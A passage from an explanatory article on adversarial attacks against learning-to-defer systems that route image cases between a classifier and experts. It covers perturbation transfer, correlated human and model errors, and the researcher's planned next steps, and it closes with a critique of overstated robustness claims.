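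Network experts have less protection. An attacker with a copy of the network can compute which pixels to change, and perturbations often transfer between networks with similar designs and training data. On Pascal VOC, the rejector and both experts are versions of the same detector, Faster R-CNN with a MobileNet backbone, and the experts learned from parts of the same photo collection. A perturbation that fools the rejector could therefore easily fool the expert that receives the case. On CIFAR-10, the experts are deeper networks with a similar design to the classifier that the attacker targets. A service that hands cases to a larger network should test that network on the same altered inputs.

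The simulated experts on CIFAR-100 also make random mistakes within a class, so a blurred photograph is no harder for them than a sharp one. In practice, doctors and models often struggle with the same difficult images. If the model also gets wrong every photograph that the dermatologist misjudges, she can correct its answer on only 12% of the photographs instead of 23%, and the best-informed attacker in the earlier table raises the loss to 0.314 instead of 0.418. The model's error rate and the dermatologist's are the same in both cases, so a test needs answers from the model and a real expert on the same photographs to measure how much harm a missed deferral does.

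### What the researchers plan next

*Towards Robust Human–AI Decision-Making via Learning-to-Defer* (Montreuil, 2026) summarises Montreuil's doctoral work, including the line of research that both defences belong to, and lists its open questions. His current projects include routing language-model output token by token (roughly word by word), so that a larger model writes only the parts where the smaller one is unsure. Another lets experts enter and leave the pool while the system runs, as doctors do when their shifts change. A third covers partial deferral.

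He also names two theoretical limits. Training with a consistent surrogate can still miss the best available solution when the system can choose only from a restricted family of functions. One-stage methods so far handle only classification and regression, so he proposes extending them to ranking, cases with several labels, and structured outputs.

The list omits stronger attacks, independent tests and human experts who see altered inputs. The summary presents robustness as already achieved, with defended systems that "recover the Bayes-optimal policy even under adversarial perturbations". This is a theoretical result for when training reaches the minimum of the right loss, and the experiments did not measure it.
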